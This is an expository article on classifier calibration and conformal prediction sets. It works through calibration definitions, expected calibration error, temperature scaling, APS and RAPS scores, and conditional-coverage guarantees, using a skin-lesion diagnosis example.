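# Classifier calibration and the conditional coverage of prediction sets

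## Probabilities, prediction sets and what each promises

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers also give each class a score, and researchers have two established ways of turning these scores into a usable statement of uncertainty. Calibration treats the scores as probabilities and adjusts them to match the observed frequencies of outcomes. Weather forecasters were among the first to work on it. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed from the late 1990s, outputs a set of classes large enough to contain the true one with a stated frequency, such as nine times in ten. The common forms of both methods work with an already trained classifier, without retraining it.

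Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, trained neural networks to sort images of skin lesions into seven conditions, and the networks were right about 78% of the time. Some tasks have many more classes, such as the 419 in the main case study of *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023). In a simplified example with three conditions, nevus (an ordinary mole), melanoma and benign keratosis, a network might output 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for one photograph. These three numbers are the network's forecast for the photograph, and the largest, 0.6, is the confidence.

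If a classifier gives cancer a score of 0.3, a doctor could read it as a 30% chance of cancer, but only if about 30% of patients with that score have cancer. She might instead want a list of the diagnoses she can't yet rule out. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020) use this second need to argue for prediction sets in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers Using Conformal Prediction*. When a patient most likely has a stomach ache, they argue, ruling out stomach cancer is at least as important as making that diagnosis.

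### What makes a probability correct

Calibration is a property of groups of cases, and its definitions differ in how they form the groups. A single forecast can't be judged calibrated or miscalibrated, because the lesion in the photograph either is a melanoma or is not. Let X be a random input, Y its true label, f(X) the forecast, and fₖ(X) the probability it gives to class k. In *Beyond temperature scaling*, Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019) distinguished three definitions that earlier work had tended to conflate.

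Full calibration groups the cases that receive exactly the same forecast q, and requires

P(Y = k | f(X) = q) = qₖ for every class k and every forecast q.

Collect all the photographs with the forecast (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and 60% of them should show nevi, 30% melanomas and 10% keratoses. Confidence calibration looks only at the top class:

P(Y = top class | max f(X) = c) = c for every confidence c.

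Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. This pools (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) with (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and puts no constraint on how the remaining 0.4 divides, so it gives no support to the doctor's reading of the 0.3. Class-wise calibration takes the classes one at a time:

P(Y = k | fₖ(X) = b) = b for every class k and every probability b.

Among all lesions with a melanoma probability of 0.3, whatever the rest of the forecast, 30% should be melanomas.

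Kazantsev, Moulines and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adaptive Cumulative Mass Calibration with Conformal Prediction* that full calibration implies the two weaker forms but does not follow from either. Nor does it follow from both together. Suppose that a network only ever outputs the six orderings of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, all equally often. When it outputs (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) or (0.3, 0.1, 0.6), nevi are five percentage points more common than forecast and melanomas five points less common. For the other three orderings, the errors are reversed. Every group used to check class-wise calibration then contains one ordering of each kind, so the errors cancel, as they also do for the top class. The network therefore meets both weaker forms of calibration even though every forecast it issues is wrong.

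Full calibration is also the hardest version to check, because with many classes hardly any two photographs receive the same forecast, so there is no group in which to count labels. It is weaker than it sounds. A classifier that ignores the photograph and always forecasts the overall class frequencies is almost perfectly calibrated, as Kull and colleagues observe, but gives the doctor no information about her patient. Calibration can also hide differences between patients who receive the same forecast. Half of the photographs that share the forecast (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) might carry a true melanoma risk of 0.5 and the other half a risk of 0.1. The average is 0.3, so the forecast is calibrated for melanoma, although it is wrong for all of those patients.

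### Measuring the error and correcting it

The usual summary number is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which concerns confidence calibration only. One sorts test cases into bins by confidence, compares accuracy with average confidence inside each bin, and averages the absolute gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ over bins of (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

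Take 200 lesions, a seven-condition network and three bins of equal width. Twenty lesions fall in the lowest bin, with an average confidence of 0.30, and the network is right on 8 of them, an accuracy of 0.40. Eighty fall in the middle bin, with an average confidence of 0.55 and 40 correct, or 0.50. The top bin holds the remaining hundred, with an average confidence of 0.90 and 80 correct. The gaps are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.10, so

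ECE = 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.08.

The network is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other two, and taking absolute values prevents these errors from cancelling. Comparing overall confidence (0.70) with overall accuracy (0.64) would show a gap of only 0.06. Class-wise ECE applies the same calculation to the predicted probability of each class and averages the results over the classes. Errors can still cancel within a bin, so a low value of either measure is weaker evidence of good calibration than it seems.

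The standard correction is temperature scaling, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, introduced for this purpose. The last layer of a network produces one raw number per class, its logit z. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each of them and dividing by the sum. Temperature scaling first divides every logit by a single positive number T:

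fₖ(x) = exp(zₖ/T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

A temperature T above 1 flattens the forecast, and one below 1 sharpens it. At T = 2, the forecast (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) becomes roughly (0.47, 0.33, 0.19). The order of the classes never changes, so accuracy doesn't either. To choose T, one finds the value that makes the labels most likely on labelled data that the network has not trained on.

Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to reduce the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26% on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. *VOLTA* (2026) cites a 2021 comparison in which later architectures, including Vision Transformers, were highly accurate and well calibrated, so newer networks may need less correction. Temperature scaling is still arguably the most common calibration method, according to *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024), which adds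 that the fitted T usually exceeds 1 because networks tend to be overconfident.

Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, though, which limits what it can correct. Kull and colleagues applied it to a network for CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, and a statistical test at the 1% level could no longer reject confidence calibration. The same kind of test still rejected class-wise calibration (p < 0.0001). The probabilities for one class were systematically off in one direction and those for another class in the opposite direction, and no single temperature can correct both. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that when confidences vary continuously, no correction that keeps distinct confidences distinct, as temperature scaling does, can guarantee a low ECE for every possible population.

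### Building a prediction set

Split conformal prediction does have a guarantee, and it gets one by asking less of the probabilities. It uses them only to rank candidate labels. The recipe, as Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, lay it out, has four steps:

1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is large when label y fits input x badly. The simplest choice is one minus the probability that the classifier gives to y.
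2. Take n labelled cases that played no part in training, and compute the score of the true label in each. These are the threshold data. (Papers call them the "calibration set", which invites confusion, since nobody need calibrate any probabilities with them.)
3. Choose a tolerated miss rate α, sort the n scores in increasing order, and let the threshold q be the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
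4. For a new input x, output the set C(x) of all labels y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

Suppose there are nine threshold cases and α = 0.2, for a target of 80%. The rank in step 3 is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8. Let the nine scores, in order, be 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.72 and 0.90. The eighth is 0.72, so a set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.28. For the photograph with the forecast (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the label scores are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, so the set is {nevus, melanoma}.

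The recipe uses n + 1 instead of n because the new case has a score too. The score of its true label, still unknown, and the nine old scores make ten. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the old ones, and no two scores are equal, its score is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks. The set contains the true label exactly when that rank is eight or lower, which happens with probability 8/10. When there are too few threshold cases, the required rank does not exist. With three cases, for example, it would be the fourth of three. By convention, q is then set to infinity, so every set contains every label, including the true one.

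The general statement is the marginal guarantee:

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

and if scores never tie, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n+1). The only assumption is exchangeability, which means that the threshold cases and the new case would have the same joint distribution in any order. Independent draws from one population satisfy it. The ranking argument mentions neither accuracy nor calibration, so the guarantee holds however bad the probabilities are. If the scores were pure noise, Angelopoulos and Bates note, each set would be a random sample of the labels, just large enough to reach the target. A poor classifier costs its user larger sets, and leaves marginal coverage alone.

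Exchangeability is easy to lose in practice. Mehrtens and colleagues trained networks to find tumours in tissue slides from three clinics. Coverage met its target on slides from those clinics but fell short on slides from two others. It also fell short when they changed the proportion of tumour to healthy tissue. Resetting the threshold with 1,000 images from the new clinics restored coverage.

The coverage probability averages over the draw of the threshold data as well as the draw of the new patient, but a hospital draws its threshold data once and then keeps using the resulting threshold. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, using images of colon tissue and a 90% target. With ten threshold cases, 19% of draws gave a coverage below 85%; with 200 cases, none did.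 The 19% is close to the theoretical value. For continuous scores and independent cases, the coverage from one fixed draw follows a known Beta distribution, which for ten cases puts the chance of falling below 85% at 0.85¹⁰, or just under 20%. The risk is similar in the nine-case example above, where about one draw in five would give less than 70% coverage against a target of 80%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 threshold cases, which typically keeps coverage between 88% and 92% when the target is 90%.

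### Three scores

Any score yields the marginal guarantee, but the choice of score determines how large the prediction sets are and which cases they fail to cover. The three scores below, applied to the running example, are common in the classification literature.

| Label | Forecast | LAC | APS | RAPS (λ = 0.1, one free rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevus | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Melanoma | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
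| Keratosis | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The LAC (least ambiguous classifier) score, used in the worked example, is one minus the label's probability. It tends to give the smallest sets on average, but it applies the same probability cut-off to every input. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that it under-covers hard groups and over-covers easy ones.

APS, for adaptive prediction sets, comes from Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*. They began with an imaginary oracle that knows the true class probabilities for each input. The oracle would add labels from the likeliest downwards and stop once their total reached 1 − α. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 it would take the top two labels for a 90% target and the top one for a 50% target. The APS score of a label is accordingly the running total at which that label enters, in symbols

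s(x, y) = (sum of all probabilities larger than f_y(x)) + f_y(x).

A real classifier's probabilities can differ from the true ones, so the cut-off on the running total comes from the threshold data instead of being set to 1 − α. If sets that reach a total of 0.93 cover 90% of the threshold cases, the cut-off for 90% coverage is roughly 0.93.

The running total moves in jumps, here from 0.6 to 0.9, so the oracle's sets often exceed the target coverage. Romano and colleagues remove the excess by multiplying the last term, f_y(x), by a random number u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For the 50% target, the oracle would then output {nevus} five times in six and an empty set otherwise, for a coverage of exactly 5/6 × 0.6 = 0.5. Many implementations leave out the randomness, and some add one more label so that no set is empty. An experiment's coverage and set sizes can differ noticeably depending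 on which variant it used.

With many classes APS runs into trouble at the bottom of the list, where a network's tiny probabilities are mostly noise and the order of the labels is close to arbitrary. When some true labels sit deep in that tail, the cut-off has to rise to reach them, and the sets swell for everyone. RAPS, the regularised version that Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed in their 2020 paper on image classifiers, adds a penalty for low rank:

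s(x, y) = (sum of all probabilities larger than f_y(x)) + u × f_y(x) + λ × max(0, rank of y − k).

RAPS adds a penalty of λ to the score for each rank after the first k. The table sets u to 1 and k to 1. In a test of one network on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, APS sets contained 19 labels on average and RAPS sets contained 2. Both methods had a 90% coverage target and met it almost exactly. An APS score is a sum of probabilities, so a better forecast makes it a better approximation of the oracle. A RAPS score also includes the penalty, so it can exceed 1 and is not a probability.

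The algorithms in the APS and RAPS papers both have "largest" in step 3, where the method requires the k-th smallest score.

### Coverage of which cases?

Under a 90% marginal coverage guarantee, nine in ten prediction sets contain the true label, but coverage can differ between groups. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine two groups, one with 90% of the population and one with 10%. If the sets always contain the true label for the first group and never for the second, marginal coverage is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 90%, which meets the guarantee.

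The recipe can produce this result even when it works correctly. Let α = 0.1 and take 999 threshold cases, 900 easy and 99 hard, with every easy score below every hard one. The required rank is ⌈1000 × 0.9⌉ = 900, so the threshold is the largest easy score. New easy cases are then almost always covered, and the hardest tenth of patients never are. Under LAC, a network that was unsure about the hard cases would give many of them an empty set, which at least exposes the failure. If the network were confidently wrong, their sets would hold a single wrong label and look as reliable as any other.

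To demand more, one has to say for which group of cases the coverage should hold. Five versions matter here.

| Coverage | Condition | The set contains the true label in a share 1 − α of … | Is the condition known when the set is formed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | none | all cases | nothing to know |
| Class-conditional | Y = k | cases whose true label is k | no, the label is what the set is meant to find |
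| Confidence-conditional | max f(X) = c | cases with confidence c | yes |
| Forecast-conditional | f(X) = q | cases with the same full forecast q | yes |
| Input-conditional | X = x | possible labels for this one input x, weighted by their true probabilities | yes, but data rarely contain the same input twice |

Conditional miscoverage is the gap between coverage under one of these conditions and the target 1 − α, though some papers use the term for the conditional probability of a miss. Coverage can also be conditioned on other variables, such as age or skin colour. *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (2026) treats all of these as coverage given some variable Z, where Z = X for input-conditional coverage and Z indicates group membership for coverage by group.

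Four of the five versions of coverage form a chain of implications. The input determines the forecast and the forecast determines the confidence, so, by averaging, input-conditional coverage implies forecast-conditional coverage, which implies confidence-conditional coverage, which implies marginal coverage. Class-conditional coverage also implies marginal coverage, but it isn't part of the chain because the input does not in general determine the label. Without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee input-conditional coverage in any useful form from finitely many threshold cases. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) starts from this limit.

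Coverage failures by class occur in ordinary data. On the seven skin conditions, Mehrtens and colleagues used APS with 500 cases to set the threshold and met the overall target. Nevi were over-covered and the other six conditions, including melanoma, were under-covered, which is the reverse of what a clinic would want. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) also describes standard conformal prediction reaching its average coverage by substantially under-covering some classes and over-covering others.

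If the network's probabilities were correct, the oracle's rule of adding labels until their total probability reaches 1 − α should work. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports as folklore that the rule reaches the target coverage under full calibration. But temperature scaling aims for something much weaker than full calibration, and a doctor with a melanoma patient needs more than average coverage. One question is therefore whether correct probabilities also give correct coverage for each class, confidence level and patient. The reverse question is whether correct conditional coverage implies correct probabilities. Correct marginal coverage does not, since even random scores achieve it.

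## Where calibration and coverage imply each other: the proofs

If a forecast matches the true class probabilities of each individual photograph, prediction sets built from it can have input-conditional coverage. If it matches the label frequencies among all photographs with the same forecast, the sets can have forecast-conditional coverage. If it matches only the accuracy of the top class, neither kind of coverage is guaranteed.

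### Forecasts that are true for every input

Suppose that f(x) equals the true class probabilities for every input x. For a given x, let p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … be these probabilities in decreasing order, and let L be the smallest number for which p₁ + … + p_L ≥ 1 − α. The prediction set of the L most probable labels then contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α given x. This holds for every x, so the sets have input-conditional coverage. They are also as small as possible without randomization, because no set of fewer than L labels has total probability of at least 1 − α.

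This is the oracle of Romano and colleagues. To avoid overshooting the target, it leaves out the last label with probability

V = (p₁ + … + p_L − (1 − α)) ÷ p_L.

With an 80% target and the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), two labels cover 90%, an excess of 0.1, so V = 0.1 ÷ 0.3 = 1/3. The set is {nevus} one time in three and {nevus, melanoma} otherwise, so its coverage is 0.6 + 2/3 × 0.3 = 0.8. Leaving out a label of probability p_L in a share V of cases always lowers coverage by V × p_L, which is exactly the excess. The drawback is that two patients with identical photographs can receive different sets for no medical reason.

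The same randomness explains why APS, the running-total score, suits this purpose. For the example photograph, the true label is nevus 60% of the time, melanoma 30%, and keratosis 10%. The randomized APS score is spread evenly between 0 and 0.6 when the label is nevus, between 0.6 and 0.9 when it is melanoma, and between 0.9 and 1 when it is keratosis, so the score is below any value t between 0 and 1 with probability t. The same holds for every other photograph, so a single threshold of 1 − α is right for all of them, and the conformal recipe will find roughly that value with enough threshold data.

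Most other scores lack this property even when the probabilities are perfect. Under LAC, which uses one minus the label's probability, the true label of the example photograph scores 0.4, 0.7 or 0.9, while a lesion that is certainly a nevus always scores 0. No single cut-off gives both exactly the target coverage. Romano and colleagues simulated a ten-class problem and gave each method the true probabilities. With a 90% target, APS kept its coverage even in the worst region of the input space that they could find, while a LAC-type rule fell significantly short there. So even with perfect probabilities, the rule that turns them into sets has to add them up to achieve conditional coverage.

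### Forecasts that are only calibrated

No real classifier knows the true probabilities for every input. Full calibration asks for less, since it constrains only the label frequencies among inputs with the same forecast. Take any rule S that computes a set from the forecast alone. All inputs with the forecast q then get the same set S(q), and

P(Y ∈ S(q) | f(X) = q) = Σ P(Y = k | f(X) = q) = Σ qₖ,

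where both sums run over the labels k in S(q). The first equality holds because each case has exactly one label, and the second is the definition of full calibration. Among photographs with the forecast (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the set {nevus, melanoma} covers 0.6 + 0.3 = 90% and the set {melanoma, keratosis} covers 40%. If S adds labels until their total reaches 1 − α, coverage is at least 1 − α for every forecast. By averaging, it is also at least 1 − α for every confidence level and every set size.

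The converse also holds. If every set computed from the forecast contains the true label with a frequency equal to the sum of its labels' forecast probabilities, then this is true of the set {k} for each label k, which is full calibration.

Full calibration makes a set's coverage known, but that coverage need not equal the target. The LAC rule of the previous section, with its 80% target, included every label with a probability of at least 0.28. For the forecast (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) its set covers 90%, but for (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) the set is {nevus} alone and covers 70%, which is below the target. A doctor with a calibrated forecast could work out both figures by adding the probabilities of the labels in each set.

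If a classifier is only confidence-calibrated, the forecast probabilities of the labels in a set need not add up to the set's coverage. Suppose that nevi, melanomas and keratoses occur with frequencies 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 among photographs with the forecast (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The top class is right 60% of the time, so confidence calibration holds, and the errors in the other two probabilities do not raise the ECE. But the set {nevus, melanoma} contains the true label 70% of the time, not the 90% obtained by adding the forecast probabilities. When confidence is 0.6 and calibrated, the coverage of the top two labels can be anything from 60% to 100%.

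Confidence calibration does guarantee coverage in one case, when confidence is at least 1 − α. The rule then stops after the top label, so the set's coverage is the accuracy of the top class, and calibration ensures that this accuracy reaches the target at each such confidence level. If a network's confidence is this high on most inputs, the guarantee applies to most of its sets. It does not apply to sets with two or more labels, which belong to the harder cases.

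Class-wise calibration has a similar weakness, which Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024) illustrate with cats and dogs in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*. A predictor can be calibrated for "cat" and for "dog" separately while the sum of the two probabilities is a poor forecast of "cat or dog". Suppose there are three equally large groups of images. On the first, the network gives each animal 0.4 and each occurs 30% of the time. On the second, it gives 0.4 to cat but not to dog, and cats occur 50% of the time. The third is the same as the second with cat and dog swapped. Each animal's 0.4 is then right on average, but on the first group the set {cat, dog} has a total predicted probability of 0.8 and contains the true label only 60% of the time.

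The proof for full calibration degrades gently. If class k occurs with frequency rₖ instead of qₖ among inputs with the forecast q, the coverage of a set is off by the sum of rₖ − qₖ over its labels. Since both lists of numbers add up to 1, this error is never more than half of the total absolute difference between them:

|coverage − stated coverage| ≤ ½ Σ |rₖ − qₖ|.

In the failed example, the right-hand side is ½ × (0 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2, which equals the drop from 90% to 70%.

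Full calibration is hard to check with many classes. Gopalan and colleagues prove that even telling a perfectly calibrated predictor from one that is far from calibrated takes a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of classes. Their proof compares two situations in which the predictor makes a huge number of different forecasts, all well separated. In the first, each case's label is drawn at random with the forecast probabilities. In the second, each forecast has one fixed label, drawn once with those probabilities and repeated whenever the forecast recurs. The second predictor is badly miscalibrated, but the data look the same in both situations until some forecast appears twice. By the birthday paradox, that takes about as many samples as the square root of the number of forecasts.

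### From coverage back to probabilities

Kazantsev and colleagues describe a thought experiment that goes the other way. Suppose that for one input someone supplies valid prediction sets at every coverage level, but no probabilities. For the example photograph, with true probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the set is {nevus} for targets up to 60%, {nevus, melanoma} for targets up to 90%, and all three labels beyond that. If coverage is exact at the points where the set changes, each label's probability is the difference between two coverage levels:

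- nevus: 0.6 − 0 = 0.6
- melanoma: 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3
- keratosis: 1 − 0.9 = 0.1

Repeating this for every input recovers the true probabilities. Kazantsev and colleagues use this link to motivate a recalibration algorithm based on prediction sets.

The subtraction rests on strong assumptions. It needs sets for all levels, because the 90% set alone shows only that keratosis has probability 0.1, not how the rest divides between nevus and melanoma. It also needs exact coverage at the levels where the set grows, whereas conformal methods usually guarantee only a minimum. If cautious sets grew at 50% and 85% instead of 60% and 90%, subtraction would give 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15. Finally, coverage must hold for the particular input. Under forecast-conditional coverage, the same subtraction gives the label frequencies among all inputs that share the forecast. Those frequencies form a fully calibrated forecast,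 which can still be wrong about the individual patient.

The proof depends most on the assumption that the sets grow by one label at a time. Suppose a procedure ignores the photograph and outputs all three labels with probability 1 − α and the empty set otherwise. Its coverage is exactly 1 − α for every input and at every level, yet it contains no information about any class. Because all the labels enter together, we can't recover the probability of a single label by subtracting one coverage level from another. Exact conditional coverage therefore implies correct probabilities only for sets that already rank the labels and separate them.

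### One equation for both goals

Both goals compare an outcome with a stated number, and this allows a common form. Write 1{…} for a quantity that is 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 when it is false. For probabilities, the outcome is 1{Y = k} and the stated number is fₖ(X). For coverage, the outcome is 1{Y ∈ C(X)} and the stated number is 1 − α. In each case one demands that the difference average out to zero after multiplication by a weight function w:

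E[Σₖ wₖ(f(X)) × (1{Y = k} − fₖ(X))] = 0 for probabilities,

E[w(X) × (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α))] = 0 for coverage.

E is the average over the population. The first equation is weighted calibration, which Gopalan and colleagues adopt from earlier work and use to express all the usual kinds of calibration. The second comes from *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023). The strength of either condition depends on the family of weight functions for which it must hold.

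With the constant weight w = 1, the second equation is marginal coverage. A forecaster who says that every set contains the true label with probability 1 − α is calibrated exactly when marginal coverage is 1 − α, but this forecast doesn't help the doctor tell a reliable set from an unreliable one.

Other weights can detect coverage failures that the constant weight misses. In the earlier example of two groups, sets always covered the 90% majority and never covered the 10% minority. With a 90% target, coverage differs from the target by +0.1 for the majority and −0.9 for the minority. The constant weight gives 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so marginal coverage holds. A weight of 1 on the minority and 0 on the majority gives 0.1 × (−0.9) = −0.09, which reveals the minority's undercoverage.

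If the equation holds for every weight function of x, the result is input-conditional coverage. With a weight of +1 where coverage exceeds the target and −1 where it falls short, the average equals the average absolute gap, which is zero only if the gap is zero for all inputs outside a set of probability zero. Duchi states the one-sided version in *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, where coverage of at least 1 − α corresponds to an inequality for all non-negative weights.

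| The weight may depend on | Demand on the probabilities | Demand on the sets |
|---|---|---|
| nothing (constant) | average forecast equals the overall class frequencies | marginal coverage |
| the confidence | confidence calibration (with weight on the top class only) | confidence-conditional coverage |
| membership in listed groups | multiaccuracy | group-conditional coverage |
| group membership and the predicted value | multicalibration | multivalid coverage |
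| the full forecast | full calibration | forecast-conditional coverage |
| the input | forecast equals the true probabilities | input-conditional coverage |
| the true label | certainty about every case | class-conditional coverage |

Multiaccuracy and multicalibration come from research on fairness. Multiaccuracy requires predictions to be right on average within each of many groups, which may overlap, and multicalibration requires them to be calibrated within each group.

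The parallel fails in the last row. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the coverage equation to weights that depend on the label as well as the input, and the weight 1{Y = k} gives class-conditional coverage for class k. Prediction sets can meet this requirement, if necessary by including class k very often. For probabilities, the corresponding requirement is that fₖ(X) average 1 among cases whose label is k, so the classifier would have to be certain of every such case. Class-conditional coverage is therefore not the set version of any kind of calibration, and there is no reason to expect calibrating a classifier to produce it.

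Weights can also be used to measure the size of a failure. *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* subtracts the square of the weight from the product of weight and gap, then maximizes the average over a family of weights. For a gap g, the expression wg − w² is largest at w = g/2, where it equals g²/4. The maximum average is a quarter of the mean squared coverage error if the family contains g/2. Otherwise, it can underestimate the error or miss it entirely. In the two-group example, the mean squared error is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09, but a family of constant weights would give zero.

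### How much calibration a set needs

The weights also show that the oracle's rule can reach its target with much less than full calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, a paper about confidence in language models, sketches the argument in an appendix. Let T be the set of top labels whose probabilities reach 1 − α, and let the weight be 1 for the labels in T and 0 for the others. The calibration equation then reads

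P(Y ∈ T) = E[total probability of the labels in T] ≥ 1 − α.

For marginal coverage, one weight function for each coverage level is enough, because only the total matters. The network from the previous section that issued six orderings of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 satisfies this weaker condition at every level, although each of its forecasts is wrong. Its top two labels cover 90% on average, but 85%, 90% or 95% depending on the ordering, so the condition does not guarantee coverage conditional on the forecast.

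The same appendix connects this condition with training. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. If one adds a small amount ε to the logits of all labels in T, the loss on a case changes at the rate

(total probability of T) − 1{Y ∈ T}.

When no adjustment of this kind can lower the average loss, the average rate must be zero, and the sets cover exactly as often as their probabilities imply. Ordinary training can therefore produce marginal coverage as a by-product, as long as it leaves no such adjustment that would lower the loss.

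Temperature scaling fits the same scheme, and the comparison shows how little it enforces. Changing the temperature moves the logits z in a single direction, namely in proportion to themselves. At the best temperature the loss cannot improve in that direction, which means that

E[logit of the true label] = E[Σₖ fₖ(X) × zₖ(X)].

The average logit of the true label equals the average logit that the forecast predicts. This is weighted calibration with the logits as the only weight function. The equation doesn't involve a confidence level or a prediction set, so it doesn't guarantee confidence calibration or coverage.

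Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues (2023), in *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making*, turned the idea of choosing weights to suit the sets into an algorithm. Their method issues probabilities for one case after another, without assuming that the cases come from a fixed population. For each label k, it keeps the stated probability of k correct on average over the cases in which k enters the set. In the notation above,

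E[1{k ∈ S(X)} × (1{Y = k} − fₖ(X))] = 0 for every k.

Adding these equations over all labels gives P(Y ∈ S(X)) = E[sum of the predicted probabilities of the labels in S(X)]. Noarov and colleagues call this transparent coverage, because the user can find the coverage by adding up the predicted probabilities as if they were true. Multiplying the weights by an indicator of set size or demographic group gives the same property for each size or group. The number of conditions grows with the number of labels, set rules and groups, but stays far below the exponential number that full calibration would need. After t cases, the error is on the order of 1/√t, up to logarithmic factors.

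### Coverage over many groups

For prediction sets, the middle rows of the table are the practical ones, and methods exist for them that adjust the threshold without changing the classifier's probabilities. If the groups do not overlap, one can run the standard recipe separately in each. Overlap makes this harder because a patient may be over 70 and also have dark skin, and the two groups may need different thresholds. Using the larger threshold is safe but covers too much.

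In *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, Jung, Noarov and colleagues (2022) replace the single threshold with a starting value plus a number λ_g for each group g that contains the input. They choose these numbers by minimizing the pinball loss. For a 90% target, this loss is 0.9 times the distance between the true label's score and the threshold when the score is above the threshold, and 0.1 times that distance when it is below.

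Raising λ_g by a tiny ε adds 0.1ε to the loss of every covered case in group g and subtracts 0.9ε from the loss of every missed case. At the minimum these changes balance, so the group contains nine covered cases for every missed one, which is the required 90% coverage. The same holds for every other group at once, whether or not the groups overlap. The coverage equation therefore holds when the weight is any group indicator or any weighted sum of them.

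A procedure that outputs all labels nine times in ten and none otherwise still satisfies group-conditional coverage. Jung and colleagues exclude it by requiring coverage given both the group and the threshold that the input received, which they call multivalid coverage. The threshold corresponds to the forecast in calibration, since it is the value that the method predicts for each input. Their second algorithm repeatedly finds a combination of group and threshold with the wrong coverage and shifts the threshold for only those inputs. Each shift lowers the pinball loss by at least a fixed amount, so the process has to end. In tests on census data from ten US states, with groups defined by race and gender, both algorithms achieved markedly better coverage by group than a single threshold did.

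The balance between covered and missed cases is exact only for the population. On limited threshold data the fitted numbers partly follow chance, and Gibbs and colleagues found in simulations that this form of quantile regression can under-cover badly even with samples that many would consider large. Their remedy is to include the new case in the fit. For each candidate label, they add the score it would have to the threshold data, refit the threshold function and keep the label if its score lies below the refitted value. For any finite collection of groups, coverage in group G is then at least 1 − α and at most

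1 − α + (number of groups) ÷ ((n + 1) × P(X ∈ G)).

With 999 threshold cases and five groups, coverage in a group that makes up 10% of the population exceeds 1 − α by at most 5 ÷ (1000 × 0.1) = 5 percentage points. For a group that makes up 1%, the bound is 50 points, which is too large to be informative. A randomized version has coverage of exactly 1 − α in every group.

Gibbs and colleagues also interpret the weights as changes of population. Giving older patients twice the weight produces the average for a clinic where the ratio of older to younger patients is twice as high. Coverage for every non-negative weight in the family therefore guarantees coverage in every clinic whose mix of patients the family can describe, as long as patients with the same photograph have the same chances of each diagnosis at every clinic. This solves part of the problem that Mehrtens and colleagues had when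 they used their networks at new hospitals, but only for shifts that someone anticipated when choosing the weights.

The exact guarantee is an average over draws of the threshold data. For a single draw, Duchi gives plain quantile regression a better report. With high probability over the draw, its miss rate in a group exceeds α by an amount of the order

√(α ÷ P(X ∈ G) × d log n ÷ n),

plus smaller terms, where d is the number of groups. No method that thresholds a score can improve on the general rate by more than logarithmic factors. Both results put a price on ambition, since coverage becomes less certain as groups become rarer or more numerous.

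In practice, the remaining error has more than one cause. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (Min, Peng and Zou, 2026) bounds conditional miscoverage for numerical outcomes by three terms. The first is the distance between the score and the one that unlimited data would produce. The second comes from having limited data to set the threshold. The third, the intrinsic mismatch, is the difference between the threshold the method would reach with unlimited data and the one that the particular input or group needs.

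More data shrinks the first two terms but not the third. Applied to classification, this explains the oracle's behaviour. With true probabilities, randomized APS has no mismatch because its scores have the same distribution for every input, whereas LAC has a mismatch at any sample size. APS also has a mismatch if the classifier converges to forecasts that are calibrated but do not match the true probabilities for each input.

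## Where the two goals come apart: counterexamples and impossibility results

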